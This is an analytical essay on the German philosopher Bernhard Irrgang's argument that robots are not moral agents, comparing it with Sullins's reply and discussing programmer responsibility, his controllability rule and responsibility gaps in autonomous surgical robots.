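# Bernhard Irrgang on responsibility for autonomous robots

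## Irrgang's work and the question he asked about robots

Bernhard Irrgang (22 August 1953 – 7 February 2024) was a German philosopher of technology who taught at the Technical University of Dresden from 1993 to 2019. His many writings include a handful of texts, from 2005 onwards, on whether a robot can act morally. He argued that it cannot, since it carries out patterns of action that people have laid down in advance. In his view, a robot is not a subject who acts, so humans must remain responsible for what it does.

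The question belongs to robot ethics, a young field with two branches. In one, philosophers ask whether robots could be moral patients, beings that others can wrong and that may have rights. In the other, they ask whether robots could be moral agents, beings that can act morally or immorally and be held to account for it. Most people would consider a dog a moral patient but not a moral agent. In *Social Robotics*, a lecture course at Freiburg, Lindner, Wächter and Nebel (2019) say that a moral agent can make moral judgments based on some notion of right and wrong, and that others can hold it responsible for its actions. The second condition affects who can be blamed when, for example, a delivery robot knocks someone down. If the robot is a moral agent, it could in principle bear some of the blame. If it is not, people must bear all of it, and someone has to determine which people.

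Irrgang's 2006 article "Ethical Acts in Robotics" does not use the term "moral agent", though words for acting and action appear more than a hundred times, according to a close reading by Windisch (2019) in the Vienna master's thesis *Roboter als moral agents und das Kriterium der moralischen Verantwortung*. Irrgang asks in the article whether computers and robots can "act morally". Following the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, he splits this into two questions, whether the machine itself can act and whether anyone can evaluate what it does. He would answer no to the first and yes to the second.

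Irrgang's view of responsibility rests on a distinction he draws in the same article between "the descriptive analysis of causality" and "the normative expression of responsibility". A roof tile that slides off in a storm and breaks a window is causally responsible because it brought about the damage, but nobody expects the tile to answer for it. Moral responsibility, Irrgang's normative sense, means being the one who must answer, and a householder who knew the roof was loose may be morally responsible without ever having touched the tile. Irrgang describes this second sense in awkward English as "the someone-real-responsible-person". Windisch takes the phrase to tie moral responsibility to being a person, and it is hard to see what else it could mean. Irrgang did not use his terms strictly, though, and also writes that "Computers are made responsible for their decisions." Windisch reads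 this as causal responsibility only, but it could equally be a remark about how people talk.

### A career mostly spent on other subjects

Irrgang studied philosophy, Catholic theology, German and Indology at Würzburg, and philosophy and theology at Passau and Munich, according to DLA Marbach's archive record *Irrgang, Bernhard (1953-2024)*. His colleague Johannes Rohbeck's *Obituary for Prof. em. Dr. Dr. Bernhard Irrgang* (2024) counts him among the first professors of Dresden's Institute of Philosophy, which dates from 1992. In his early years there, Irrgang headed the university's Center for Interdisciplinary Technology Research, where he helped bring the new humanities faculty together with the older science and engineering faculties. He advised several institutions on policy and built research contacts in Europe, India and Latin America.

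He published almost thirty monographs, few of them about robots. Steiner Verlag's *Bernhard Irrgang*, a publisher's profile, lists his main fields as the history of philosophy, the cultural theory of technology, and applied ethics, including ecological, medical and intercultural environmental ethics. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Bernhard Irrgang* runs from a 1996 handbook article on the ethics of genetics to 2016 pieces on health, illness and "hypermodern" technology. He spent more time on artificial intelligence near the end. The latest titles in RelBib's *Irrgang, Bernhard 1953-2024*, a library record, include one on data-centred biology and AI and another on trust in autonomous technology.

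Rohbeck adds that Irrgang took the Christian image of the human being as his guide in the ethics of technology. That may explain why he was so sure so early that machines would not become moral beings. His arguments about robots draw on phenomenology and the history of machines, not on this image, so a reader doesn't need religious commitments to assess them.

### Technology as something people handle

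Irrgang called his method phenomenological and hermeneutic. Phenomenology, the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, describes things as they appear to someone who experiences them. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, which philosophers first developed for texts. A hermeneutic philosopher of technology tries to understand a machine by interpreting how people handle it within a practice and a culture. Irrgang wanted this understanding to complement scientific explanation, not replace it. He had learned from Martin Heidegger, the best-known German philosopher of technology, but in his own chapter of Funk and Irrgang's *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014) he complains that Heidegger hid real findings behind "word-magic".

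Irrgang starts the chapter by distinguishing technique from technology, a distinction he thought American usage blurs. Technique covers technical abilities, the artefacts people make with them, and the use of those artefacts, as with a potter's skill, the pot and the cooking done in it. Technology covers technical knowledge, its teaching, and the machines and large structures that result from it, so it includes materials science and the tile factory. The two coexist and affect each other, and Irrgang calls their sum the technical world.

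He then follows artefacts through a cycle of production, use and disposal. Each stage involves both what people do and a physical, chemical or biological operation that can be described without mentioning anyone. Much of his thinking about robots is already present in this distinction, because the operation is the part an engineer can rebuild.

Most of what the description misses is what Irrgang calls handling knowledge, a person's implicit sense of what effect a tool will have. People can use this know-how without being able to spell it out. Some animals have a version of it, and Irrgang's example is the gull and the clam. He says the human version differs because it is connected to everything else a person knows about the world, including that they will die, and because it is always partly creative.

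In a separate paper, *Intersubjectivity, "Other Intelligences" and the Philosophical Constitution of the Human-Robotics-Interaction*, Irrgang turns this into a rule of method, the "thesis of handling" (*Umgangsthese*). One should consider machines, animals and humans as wholes, within the practice in which people deal with them, and not compare them one capacity at a time. Someone who compares capacities will see machines acquire one after another. In the standard example, which Irrgang recounts, the chess champion Garry Kasparov found the play of the computer Deep Blue intuitive and inventive, although the machine had calculated what a human player would have done by feel. On the thesis of handling, such a success does not bring the machine closer to being a person, because Irrgang does not measure that distance in capacities. This protects his position from many counterexamples, but it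 also means that the position needs support other than a record of what robots fail to do.

### Routine making, practice, and what a machine can take over

That support comes partly from Aristotle. The 2014 chapter describes three kinds of involvement with technology, using Greek names from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. *Poiesis* is the routine production of things, which slaves did in antiquity and labourers did later. *Praxis* is technical practice in a fuller sense, such as planning and then building a house, where the builder has room for design and must fit the work to a particular site and way of life. *Theoria* is reflection on both, from engineering science to the philosophy and ethics of technology.

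Irrgang holds that only the first can pass to machines. His reasoning is roughly that someone doing routine work repeats a sequence of steps towards a goal that somebody else has set, so an observer can write the sequence down without describing the person who performs it. An engineer can then try to build a machine that carries it out, as engineers did in the Industrial Revolution when they mechanised the movements of spinners and weavers. Irrgang calls such a transferable sequence an action scheme (*Handlungsschema*), a pattern of action whose goal and intention someone has fixed in advance. Once the scheme is in a machine, he says, it is no longer technical practice, and the three dimensions of practice have shrunk to one, that of a process running its course.

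Repair, maintenance, modernisation and design remain human tasks because they require creative handling. This depends on implicit knowledge, which Irrgang says no algorithm can simulate. In one of his examples, the service robot Car-O-bot opens a door easily but cannot cope when the frame has warped and the door sticks. A welding robot has the same problem when the assembly line stops.

On this view, robots are a recent development in a long history. Irrgang quotes the passage of the *Politics* in which Aristotle imagines tools that work on command, so that masters would no longer need slaves, and he sees the robot as taking the slave's place. He finds no difference in principle between a humanoid robot and an automatic loom.

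Irrgang distinguishes *poiesis* from *praxis* differently than Aristotle does. In the pages of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Irrgang cites, building is the example of *poiesis*, or making, which aims at a product distinct from the activity. In *praxis*, acting well is itself the end. Irrgang in effect separates routine work from work that requires judgment, so he counts an architect as a practitioner, whereas Aristotle's test makes an architect a maker. Irrgang was entitled to change the distinction, and he says himself that the classical concept of *poiesis* no longer fits technical reality. But the change makes his claim that only *poiesis* can pass to machines close to true by definition, since routine work is more or less the work one can write down. His substantive claim is that implicit knowledge cannot be transferred to a machine.

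Irrgang is more flexible here than his slogans suggest. He expects engineers to extend action schemes from making things to perception and movement, and he allows that robots may even learn patterns of behaviour. He denies that this would be human learning, because the robot would have no first-person or second-person perspective. Machines could therefore become much more capable without undermining his position, provided his point about perspectives holds.

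### The lived body and the three perspectives

German has two words for the body. *Körper* is the body as a physical object, which a doctor can weigh. *Leib*, translated as "lived body", is the body as experienced and used by the person who has it. Irrgang takes the distinction from Merleau-Ponty, who uses touch as his example. A person can see his or her right hand among the other things in the room and can also feel it. Irrgang regards the lived body as combining nature, artifice and humanity in one being, and so as the model for understanding how people relate to others of any kind.

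Irrgang distinguishes three perspectives, which can be illustrated by someone tying a shoelace. An observer with a camera can record every movement of the fingers. This is the third-person perspective, from which science describes behaviour. The person tying the lace has the first-person perspective, which Irrgang calls the perspective of execution (*Vollzug*) because it belongs to the one doing the act rather than watching it. The second-person perspective is that of someone dealing with a "you", as a child does with the parent who teaches the knot. Irrgang says it appears between nine and twelve months of age, when an infant comes to treat another human being, usually the mother, as a person with her own intentions and norms, and he thinks morality could not develop without it. He grants animals only the first-person perspective and says robots have no perspective at all.

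### The texts on robots

Five texts carry his robot ethics.

- *Posthumanes Menschsein?* (2005) is a German book on artificial intelligence, cyberspace, robots, cyborgs and designer humans, to which Irrgang's later papers refer back for the idea of action without an acting subject.
- "Ethical Acts in Robotics", first a paper at a computer-ethics conference in Enschede in July 2005 and then an article in the magazine *Ubiquity* in September 2006, puts the question of moral action directly.
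- The paper on intersubjectivity and "other intelligences", from the journal *Prajna Vihara*, has no date in its text but cites works up to 2008, and it contains his fullest treatment of the lived body and the three perspectives.
- "Robotics as a Future Vision for Hypermodern Technologies", his chapter in the 2014 volume, sets robots within the history of technical practice and compares European with Japanese attitudes to them.
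- *Roboterbewusstsein, automatisiertes Entscheiden und Transhumanismus* (2020), a German book of 322 pages, deals according to its subtitle with the habit of describing AI in human terms, in the light of an anthropology of the lived body.

It is safest to treat all three English texts as translations, although only the *Prajna Vihara* paper credits a translator, Steffen Steinert of TU Dresden. The preface to the 2014 volume thanks three proofreaders and no translator, but whole passages of Irrgang's chapter match Steinert's version sentence for sentence in different English. Irrgang also refers to his German book *Philosophie der Technik* (2008) in both the chapter and the paper. The *Ubiquity* article has German phrases in brackets after awkward English ones.

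This affects how particular words should be read. *Handlungsschema* is "action pattern" in the 2006 article, "scheme of action" or "action-schema" in Steinert's translation, and "handling schema" in the 2014 chapter. "Handling" is the most misleading word. Steinert uses it for *Umgang*, people's dealings with things, but the 2014 chapter often uses it for *Handeln*, plain acting. The chapter's "handling without any handling subject" is therefore the same phrase as Steinert's "action without acting subject".

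The versions seem to disagree at one point about responsibility. Windisch quotes the 2006 article as saying that the consequences of a robot's disembodied action are "also attributable to the robot". Steinert renders what looks like the same German sentence as saying that the programmer is responsible for them, "and not the robot".

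## Why Irrgang denies that robots are moral agents

Irrgang never numbered the steps of his argument, but it can be put together from the three English texts:

1. To act in the full sense, an embodied subject must execute the act, which means doing it from the first-person perspective.
2. A robot only runs action schemes that people have given it. It has no perspective and no "world".
3. So what a robot does is action without an acting subject.
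4. Moral responsibility requires a participant "characterized by personality or subjectivity".
5. So a robot cannot be morally responsible.

The quoted words come from the 2006 article, and Windisch takes "personality" to mean being a person rather than having a temperament. The steps of the argument follow from one another well enough, so a critic has to reject one of the premises.

### Action without an acting subject

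The phrase sounds like a contradiction. Irrgang takes the idea from Ricoeur, who complained in *Soi-même comme un autre* (1990) that English-language philosophers of action asked what someone did and why, but lost sight of who did it. Ricoeur saw this as a flaw in a theory, but Irrgang thinks an account with no "who" describes a machine accurately, because there is no "who" behind a robot's actions even when an observer can say what it is doing and what for.

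In his chapter for Funk and Irrgang, Irrgang uses the example of a robot instructed to "collect items on Mars!" An engineer programs the goal and the course of action, and the robot drives out and picks things up. Someone watching would see every outward sign of collecting. Irrgang argues that the items end up in the container whether or not a subject collects them.

Irrgang classes both the automatic loom and the humanoid robot as tools for the same reason. The humanoid runs schemes for walking or looking as well as for making things, but in his view its face and hands don't change this. Windisch quotes him asking in 2006 how one could ever attribute a subject to such a machine, and answering "Only by a miracle!"

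The loom and the humanoid both lack execution. In the paper on intersubjectivity, Irrgang argues that no one can simulate it, because a programmer works from what an observer can record of human behaviour. Execution exists only for the person who is acting, so an observer cannot record it, and a machine that reproduces the recorded behaviour will not have it.

This is a good argument against trying to make an artificial subject by copying behaviour. It does not show that a machine could never acquire a first-person perspective in some other way, since infants acquire theirs without anyone programming it into them.

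Another reason Irrgang insists on the first-person perspective is that actions disappear without it. Raising an arm, seen as a purely physical process, is an event like any other. Positivists conclude that moral action and freedom do not exist, and Irrgang replies that we know otherwise from our self-awareness. He also finds it ironic that many people want to give moral status to machines while others explain away the human will as a by-product of nerve activity.

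People can still judge what a robot does morally, because an action scheme has a goal that they can assess without finding a subject in the machine. Someone who sees a robot forcing car doors along a street can call what it is doing wrong without supposing that the robot is guilty.

Windisch therefore finds a weak scale of agency in the 2006 article. On this scale, some things have no agency, robots have an abstract kind because they run action schemes, and humans have the full kind. Windisch finds no such scale for moral responsibility, which a being either can or cannot bear. The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn also denies that machines bear responsibility, but she is more willing to call them morally relevant agents in a restricted sense.

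### Frames, horizons and three kinds of intelligence

Irrgang says that robots have no "world", meaning that things have no significance for them, even though they have surroundings. A robot behaves within a frame, he says, whereas humans act inside a horizon. The frame of a Mars rover contains what its designers provided, such as the kinds of object to look for and the moves it can make. A geologist collecting the same stones might notice that one of them looks wrong, remember an argument with a colleague, and decide that the whole trip is in the wrong valley, all without anyone having listed these possibilities for her. Irrgang writes of this difference that "ultimately this is good", because AI is technical intelligence and people lose only some prejudices by accepting its limits.

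Irrgang draws here on Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s. He borrows a list of human abilities that includes a marginal awareness of things one is not attending to, a tolerance of ambiguity, a sense of what is essential, and a grasp of how parts make up a whole. Dreyfus argues that nobody can analyse human behaviour as the processing of separate elements by rules, because people understand one another's words against the background of a shared culture. Irrgang adds that drawing up a plausible register of terms for even one subject area takes enormous effort. He also takes from the sociologist Harry Collins the point that an observer can often find a rule that fits an action afterwards, but the rule need not hold for the next action.

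The contrast between frame and horizon is part of Irrgang's larger classification of intelligence into three kinds. He wanted a hermeneutics of these three kinds in place of "heterophenomenology", the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of studying other minds from the outside. Irrgang thought Dennett's method didn't suit people, because we meet them in the second person, or machines, because they have no experience to study.

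| Kind of intelligence | Whose | What Irrgang grants it | What he denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Other people | Consciousness, a model of oneself, awareness of the future and of death | – |
| Natural | Animals | Consciousness, perhaps self-consciousness, a first-person perspective | A second-person perspective |
| Artificial | Machines that operate autonomously | Behaviour according to programming | Consciousness, a model of itself, any perspective |

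He was not consistent about how the three are related. In the 2014 chapter he calls them "levels or stages of embodied knowledge", which makes it sound as if a machine might move up from one level to the next. In the paper on intersubjectivity he says that intelligence is "always something different" in a machine, an organism and a human body. The later parts of his argument depend on this second view.

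Animals are a problem for Irrgang's premise about responsibility. If an animal has a first-person perspective, it is a subject and executes what it does, yet nobody holds it responsible. "Subjectivity" in the premise must therefore mean more than having a first-person perspective. It probably also requires the second-person perspective, without which he thinks there would be no morality. If so, even a conscious robot would be something like an animal, and not yet a moral agent in Irrgang's sense.

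### Humans as the only measure

Windisch's main criticism is that Irrgang uses human abilities as his only measure of moral agency. In the 2006 article, Irrgang soon replaces the question of whether machines can act morally with the question of whether there are "human actions in Computer Science or in Robotics". He then compares machines with human beings in terms of soul, communication, feelings, bodily functions, consciousness, dignity, cognition and freedom, and finds that machines fall short each time. By this measure, there is no point in asking whether a robot meets the criteria, because any robot fails simply because it is not human.

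Human beings are the only moral agents anyone agrees about, so a standard of moral agency has to start with them and is not wrong merely for doing so. But Irrgang then has to explain which human features matter to responsibility and why. He does this for the first-person perspective, since he thinks that without it there are only events. He does much less for the lived body. His claim that disembodied action is action "only in the abstract sense" states his conclusion without supporting it. If a being could understand what it had done and answer for it, it is not obvious why it would also need a living body to be responsible.

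Windisch's list also shows that Irrgang does not follow his own thesis of handling, since the 2006 article mostly describes robots by isolated abilities. His denial that robots are moral agents is therefore open to objection whenever engineers produce one of the abilities he listed.

One can reserve agency for humans without relying on Merleau-Ponty's idea of the lived body, by asking which use of the word "agent" better describes what happens when people and computers work together. A machine-learning system is the product of a network of people who provide it and people who apply it, and its inner workings are often opaque even to them. If calling the system an agent makes it harder to describe this network, or to say who should answer for the outcome, that is a reason to keep the word for people. This argument would still hold if some machines turned out to have experiences, though it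 would then be rather less attractive.

### Sullins's reply

The American philosopher John Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, rejected the premise about responsibility three months after Irrgang's article appeared. He argues that a moral agent need not be a person. Sullins quotes Irrgang's line about "personality or subjectivity" and calls the requirement too restrictive. In its place he puts three conditions:

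- **Autonomy.** No other agent or user directly controls the robot.
- **Intentionality.** The robot's behaviour is so complex that observers have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm.
- **Responsibility.** Observers can make sense of the behaviour only by assuming that the robot has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

A Mars rover would not be a moral agent under these conditions. Sullins classes NASA's rovers as telerobots, whose remote operators supply the intelligence, so he and Irrgang would agree about them. They would disagree about a robot nurse that made its own decisions and behaved in ways that made sense only if it had a duty to its patients. Sullins would call it a moral agent, although he admits that nobody could yet buy such a machine.

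He says the nurse's belief that it has a duty can be "merely apparent", because nobody can prove the deeper kind of intention in human beings either. He compares robots with guide dogs. People praise both the trainer and the dog without first working out what goes on in the dog's mind.

Sullins's condition of autonomy is weaker than it sounds. Funk, who co-edited the 2014 volume with Irrgang, and Coeckelbergh point out that engineers use "autonomy" descriptively, whereas in human life and society the word is normative (Funk and Coeckelbergh 2019). Sullins says he uses the engineers' sense, and that autonomy alone does not make something a responsible agent, because bacteria would then count. His argument therefore relies on the other two conditions to get from a description of the machine to a claim about what it owes people.

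Irrgang could accept that a robot meets all three of Sullins's conditions and still deny that it is a moral agent. Each condition concerns how a robot appears to an observer, and he already accepts that the outward features of action can be present without an acting subject. From his point of view, Sullins has described only an action scheme. The comparison with the guide dog would not persuade him, because a dog has a first-person perspective. He could also ask what blaming the robot nurse would mean. A human nurse who neglects a patient can admit it, feel ashamed or resent the accusation. A machine whose beliefs are merely apparent could produce the words of an apology without anyone apologising. Irrgang did not make this last argument, but I think it is the best reply available to him, and Sullins's three conditions do not refute it.

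Sullins could make a stronger argument from Irrgang's own claims. Irrgang says that action is "a construct of interpretation, a phenomenon of attribution". He also says that we only attribute mental states to other humans, animals or machines and never describe them. If so, it is hard to see why we may not attribute a duty to the robot nurse when we cannot make sense of its behaviour any other way. Appealing to self-awareness does not help Irrgang, since each person is self-aware only in their own case.

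Irrgang relies on the second-person perspective to explain how we know that another person is someone, but its reliability is doubtful. In the 2014 chapter he says that our empathy extends to substitutes such as a beloved pet, and that people can love a technical artefact as they love a pet. This helps him explain why a robot with big round eyes seems to be someone when it is not, but it also makes it harder for him to say how we know that anyone else is someone. He says there are "good and plausible reasons" for attributing human intelligence only to humans, and his argument depends on those reasons more than he seems to have realised.

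I find Irrgang more convincing than Sullins on what responsibility requires, but less convincing on how confidently one can say who meets that requirement.

### What current machines change

Irrgang wrote the English texts when engineers still programmed most robots step by step. In the Mars example, he says that someone has to program both the goal and the course of action. The course of action no longer has to be programmed, because engineers now use language models to plan robots' tasks. These models are trained on very large amounts of text, and their makers do not write out in advance the steps for a particular task.

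This overturns the claim that people must lay down a robot's course of action beforehand, and undermines much of what Irrgang took from Dreyfus. Drawing up a register of terms took enormous effort when programmers had to spell out what words mean, but language models handle ambiguous words and changes of context without one. Irrgang's statement that a robot cannot give itself instructions no longer holds either, since language models now write plans and then follow them. This does not mean that machines have caught up with a person who can deal with a sticking door, but the limits Irrgang presented as matters of principle have turned out to be engineering problems.

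Irrgang could retreat to a broader idea of the frame. People still choose the tasks, the training data and the methods, so he might say that the whole training process pre-interprets what the model does. But upbringing does something similar to people. Sullins makes this point against another philosopher, Selmer Bringsjord, whose view he considers closely related to Irrgang's. Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold on to a globe, which stood for doing good, or to drop it, which stood for doing wrong. Bringsjord argued that PERI was no moral agent because its program determined what it did, and that adding a random element would only leave the matter to chance. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human decisions as well. If getting one's frame from elsewhere ruled out agency, humans would not be agents either.

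Irrgang has an answer to this, but it relies again on the first-person perspective. A child takes up what its parents give it and lives it as its own, whereas in his view a machine has no subject that could do this. Better planning doesn't affect that claim, because Irrgang always allowed that tasks could be done without a subject. Better sensors don't affect it either. In the 2014 chapter he grants that robots can detect bodily reactions but denies that they can develop a feeling for their body, so on his view a robot has a *Körper* but no *Leib*. His argument therefore now depends almost entirely on whether machines have a first-person perspective, and the claim about given schemes adds little to it.

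### How sure he was about robot consciousness

Irrgang's English texts differ on whether robots can be conscious of their actions. In the 2006 article, as Windisch quotes it, he writes that "by no means is it the case" that even highly complex robots can become conscious of their actions. In the paper on intersubjectivity, he says we cannot assume that programming could give a machine an awareness of its own action schemes. In the 2014 chapter, he writes that "it is not sure" whether robots can become conscious of their actions, or plan and decide like humans. He adds that text-processing programs "probably" do not understand the texts they work with.

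The difference between the 2006 and 2014 sentences about consciousness may come from the translations rather than from Irrgang growing more cautious. Both sentences follow nearly the same remark, that human potential goes beyond the technical routines of everyday life, so the two English versions probably go back to one German passage. A phrase such as *keineswegs sicher*, "by no means certain", could have lost its second word in one translation and its emphasis in the other. The 2014 chapter does not show a clear change of mind in any case, since a page earlier Irrgang lists machines as "without consciousness" without qualification.

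He returned to the subject in his 2020 book, *Roboterbewusstsein, automatisiertes Entscheiden und Transhumanismus*, whose title begins with the German for "robot consciousness". The word "anthropomorphisations" in the subtitle suggests that he still thought people who speak of conscious robots are projecting human traits onto machines.

The cautious wording suits his philosophy better than the flat denial. If we only ever attribute mental states to others, nobody can observe that a robot has none. Irrgang can say there is no good reason to attribute consciousness to a robot, and for the robots of 2006 that was surely correct. But his conclusion that a robot *cannot* be morally responsible is stronger, and to support it he would need to show that no machine could ever have a perspective of its own.

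## Whom Irrgang holds responsible when a robot causes harm

Irrgang assumed that robots "belong to the area of responsibility of humans", a phrase that Windisch quotes from the 2006 article. This does not follow simply from a robot's inability to answer for harm, since a storm cannot answer for harm either, and usually nobody is to blame when one brings down a tree. It is less clear which humans Irrgang had in mind. He plainly names the programmer once, and once makes a general remark about people who design and build things. He wrote very little about those who operate, sell or regulate robots.

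### The programmer and the designer

Irrgang holds the programmer who devised a robot's action scheme and built it into the machine responsible for the consequences of the robot's action, "and not the robot". He states this most clearly in the paper on intersubjectivity and "other intelligences", which the bibliography of his 2014 chapter dates to the second half of 2008.

Irrgang's reason follows from what an action scheme is. Suppose a programmer instructs a warehouse robot to take the shortest route, which crosses an aisle where people walk. The robot has no intentions of its own, so the only intention behind its route is the programmer's, even if she never thought about the aisle. But this reason applies only to the extent that someone wrote the scheme. When a robot learns its movements from data, the programmer writes the training procedure rather than the movements, and other people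 often supply the data and set the goal.

The matching passage in his chapter for Funk and Irrgang lacks the sentence about the programmer. The chapter's nearest equivalent is in a discussion of creative technical work such as repair, modernisation and construction. Such work is subject to morality, he says, and "The one who creates and builds these constructions is responsible for their design." This concerns human construction in general, not robots that injure people. Responsibility for a design is also narrower than responsibility for everything that happens afterwards, since a hospital may misuse a gripper that an engineer designed well.

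Still, the two statements are compatible, because in both, responsibility belongs to the person whose work left room for choice. That would seem to include maintenance staff, since Irrgang counts maintenance as creative work, but he doesn't draw this conclusion.

### One sentence in two English versions

The 2006 article appears to contain the same sentence with the opposite ending. As Windisch quotes it, the consequences "are also attributable to the robot and held responsible".

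Windisch thinks the 2006 sentence is only about causal responsibility. The rest of the article partly supports this, because Irrgang calls robots tools and ties moral responsibility to persons or subjects. When Irrgang mentions "responsibility attributed to computers", he also apparently means only that they caused something.

However, the word "attributable" is a problem for the causal reading. Two pages later Irrgang uses it, with the German *zurechenbar* in brackets, to distinguish human acts, which are "morally attributable", from the behaviour of machines, which have only implemented patterns. On the causal reading, he would have to mean mere causing in the first passage and moral responsibility in the second. "Held responsible" doesn't suit mere causing either, since nobody holds a storm responsible for the damage it causes.

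A translation error would explain more. The English is ungrammatical and omits the programmer, whom the 2008 version makes responsible. The German may have contained *auch nicht* ("not either"). A translator who overlooked the *nicht* would have written "also attributable to the robot", which is the article's exact wording. Only the German text could confirm this guess.

Alternatively, Irrgang may have changed his mind between 2006 and 2008. But that would mean he believed in 2006 that a tool could be held accountable for its consequences, which conflicts with the article's overall argument. The causal reading and the translation error both lead to the same conclusion about what he thought, and the 2008 wording is safer to cite.

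### Operators, firms and the state

In 2006 Irrgang also wrote of a "collective responsibility of humans". Windisch treats this as one of several forms of human responsibility and finds no explanation of how it works. The phrase appears on the same page as a rule about which technologies people should not build, so Irrgang may have meant that everyone shares in deciding what not to build.

Irrgang hardly discusses operators. In the 2008 paper he mentions an engineer who switches a machine on and off, or pauses it and lets it resume, but only to contrast this with bodily execution. He does not ask whether the engineer should be held responsible for what the machine does while it is running. In the 2014 chapter he notes that industrial robots cause more accidents, relative to the number installed each year, than presses, which count as dangerous machines. He concludes that people need to know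 the risks of using robots in specialised areas, but he does not say who should be held responsible for the accidents.

Kohji Ishihara, another contributor to Funk and Irrgang, asks who should be responsible if autonomous robots harm people or goods. He reports that the Japanese roboticist Susumu Tachi wanted to avoid the problem through "non-anonymity" and the idea of robots as "shadows" (*bunshin*, roughly an alter ego). Both seem intended to keep each robot linked to an identifiable person, and Irrgang proposes nothing comparable.

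Irrgang says a little more about companies. Towards the end of the chapter he complains that aggressive marketing works like hypnosis and that developers have never known what usability means. Customers should learn to ask what they really need, he says, and producers should learn from them to make appropriate technology. These demands concern useful and humane products, and a firm could meet them all without knowing what it owes someone its robot has injured. Irrgang says that legal questions will arise but does not pursue them.

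Irrgang discusses the state in one sentence, where he writes that the forces at work in large technical systems "may require a governmental regulation". His reasons, given in the surrounding passage, are that technical development organises itself without any central authority and that humanity set out on its technical path without knowing where it would end. If nobody controls technology as a whole, the state is an obvious candidate for imposing some control, but Irrgang says only that regulation may be required.

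In a passage that refers to his book *Technik als Macht* ("Technology as Power", 2007), Irrgang says that technical power consists partly of collective technical practice and partly of the authority to decide what is done with artefacts. A hospital that owns a robot has this authority although it did not program the robot. Irrgang could naturally have added that whoever has this authority also has some of the responsibility, but he does not do so in the chapter.

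*Roboterbewusstsein, automatisiertes Entscheiden und Transhumanismus* is a likely place for a fuller answer, since its title mentions "automated deciding". The German National Library lists the book under subjects including robots, embodiment and the theory of knowledge, but not ethics or responsibility. Subject headings are weak evidence of what a long book covers, but these fit a book mainly about how people misdescribe machines.

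### The controllability rule

Irrgang's most useful contribution on responsibility is a rule about what people may build. In the 2006 article, he argues that people can take responsibility for technical systems only if those systems are "controllable by humans". Nobody should therefore build a technology that is "completely out of control and can cause heavy damage", because nobody could answer for it. Windisch, who quotes both passages, takes controllability as something like a duty. People who build an uncontrollable robot make it impossible for humans to take responsibility for it. Windisch also notes that Irrgang does not say whom they would have to answer to.

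Earlier in the article, Irrgang says that society leaves more and more decisions to information systems because humans are too slow, so "control" cannot mean that someone supervises every step. In the English version, people cannot make "appropriate and aresponsible decisions" in the time available. "Aresponsible" is probably a misprint for "responsible", since Irrgang's point is that people cannot decide well at such speed, though Windisch reads it as the negation of "responsible".

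Nobody can intervene, for example, in the fraction of a second in which an airbag inflates, but engineers know what triggers it, can test it, and can remove it from the car if it proves dangerous. They have control before and after it inflates, though not during. This kind of control has to be enough under Irrgang's rule if the rule is to allow any fast machines.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, a year before Irrgang first presented his paper, the philosopher of technology Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create responsibility gaps. These are cases in which a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide, in *Verantwortungslose Maschinen?* (2024), discuss the problem for autonomous systems in medicine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

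1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and some knowledge of what they were doing.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot always predict or control what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. So when such a machine does harm that nobody could predict or control, nobody is morally responsible.

Matthias thought that programmers were changing from coders into creators of things that act independently. In his view, society must either give up powerful autonomous systems or accept gaps in responsibility.

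Irrgang is committed to much of this. His rule makes control a condition of responsibility, and the third step is his conclusion about robots. Holding the programmer responsible doesn't help him, because the second step denies that the programmer had control. He can still insist that people keep such machines out of the world. His rule amounts to the first of Matthias's two options, at least for machines that could do heavy damage. Neither the 2008 paper nor the 2014 chapter lists Matthias in its bibliography, so Irrgang may have reached this position independently.

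Real responsibility gaps are rarer than talk about them suggests. In a real gap, the harmful movement results from the system's own algorithmic decision, and no person intended or controlled it. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide exclude misuse and ordinary malfunctions, of which there have been thousands with the Da Vinci surgical system alone. They also warn that manufacturers can use the idea of a gap to escape blame, for example when a car has an "autopilot" but the driver still has to monitor it.

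### An unforeseeable error in surgery

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide imagine a robot that operates in the abdomen and has learned from records of earlier operations to compensate for the patient's breathing. It sets the timing, direction and size of the compensating movements itself, which keeps the instrument steady enough to remove a tumour close to a large blood vessel. The surgeon cannot predict or correct these movements, and neither the maker nor the programmer specified them. When one of these movements injures an artery, the harm is rather like that of a tornado passing through the operating theatre, a catastrophe for which nobody seems responsible.

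The real robots they describe are less independent. The Da Vinci system only carries out the surgeon's decisions, and the more advanced STAR robot performed a partly autonomous keyhole operation in an animal study in 2022.

Irrgang's rule does not clearly forbid the imagined robot. The robot can do heavy damage, but it is not completely out of control, because people choose the patient and the goal. Its range of action is also narrow. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide observe that a surgical system might botch an operation but would not try to commit murder. Yet nobody controls the movement that injures the artery, so by Irrgang's condition nobody can take responsibility for it. A hospital could follow his rule and still have a responsibility gap, because a machine can be neither fully controllable nor completely out of control.

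Irrgang could make the rule stricter by banning any machine whose dangerous movements people cannot control. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide accept that a ban may be plausible for autonomous weapons, but they think it unlikely to be right for life-saving medicine, since some operations would be impossible without a robot's precision. If no surgeon can safely remove a patient's tumour by hand, the patient gains little from a rule that guarantees someone would have been responsible for any harm.

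A better reply is that if there are machines people ought not to build, then people must answer for building them. The makers could not foresee this particular movement, but they knew they were releasing a machine that moves unpredictably for use near arteries. The hospital that bought it and the surgeon who chose it for this patient could have known this too. Irrgang doesn't spell out this step, but it makes the best sense of his rule. It moves responsibility from the moment of injury back to earlier decisions that people did control.

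This works well if the makers tested the robot too little or the hospital ignored warnings. It works less well if everyone was careful and the robot injures fewer patients than surgeons do, because the decision to build it was then right and nobody is to blame. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide say that when a patient dies in an operation performed correctly, the surgeon is at most causally responsible. One could say the same of the careful makers and conclude that there is no gap to fill. But a patient injured by the robot has nobody to blame, even though the patient could have blamed a human surgeon who carelessly made the same movement.

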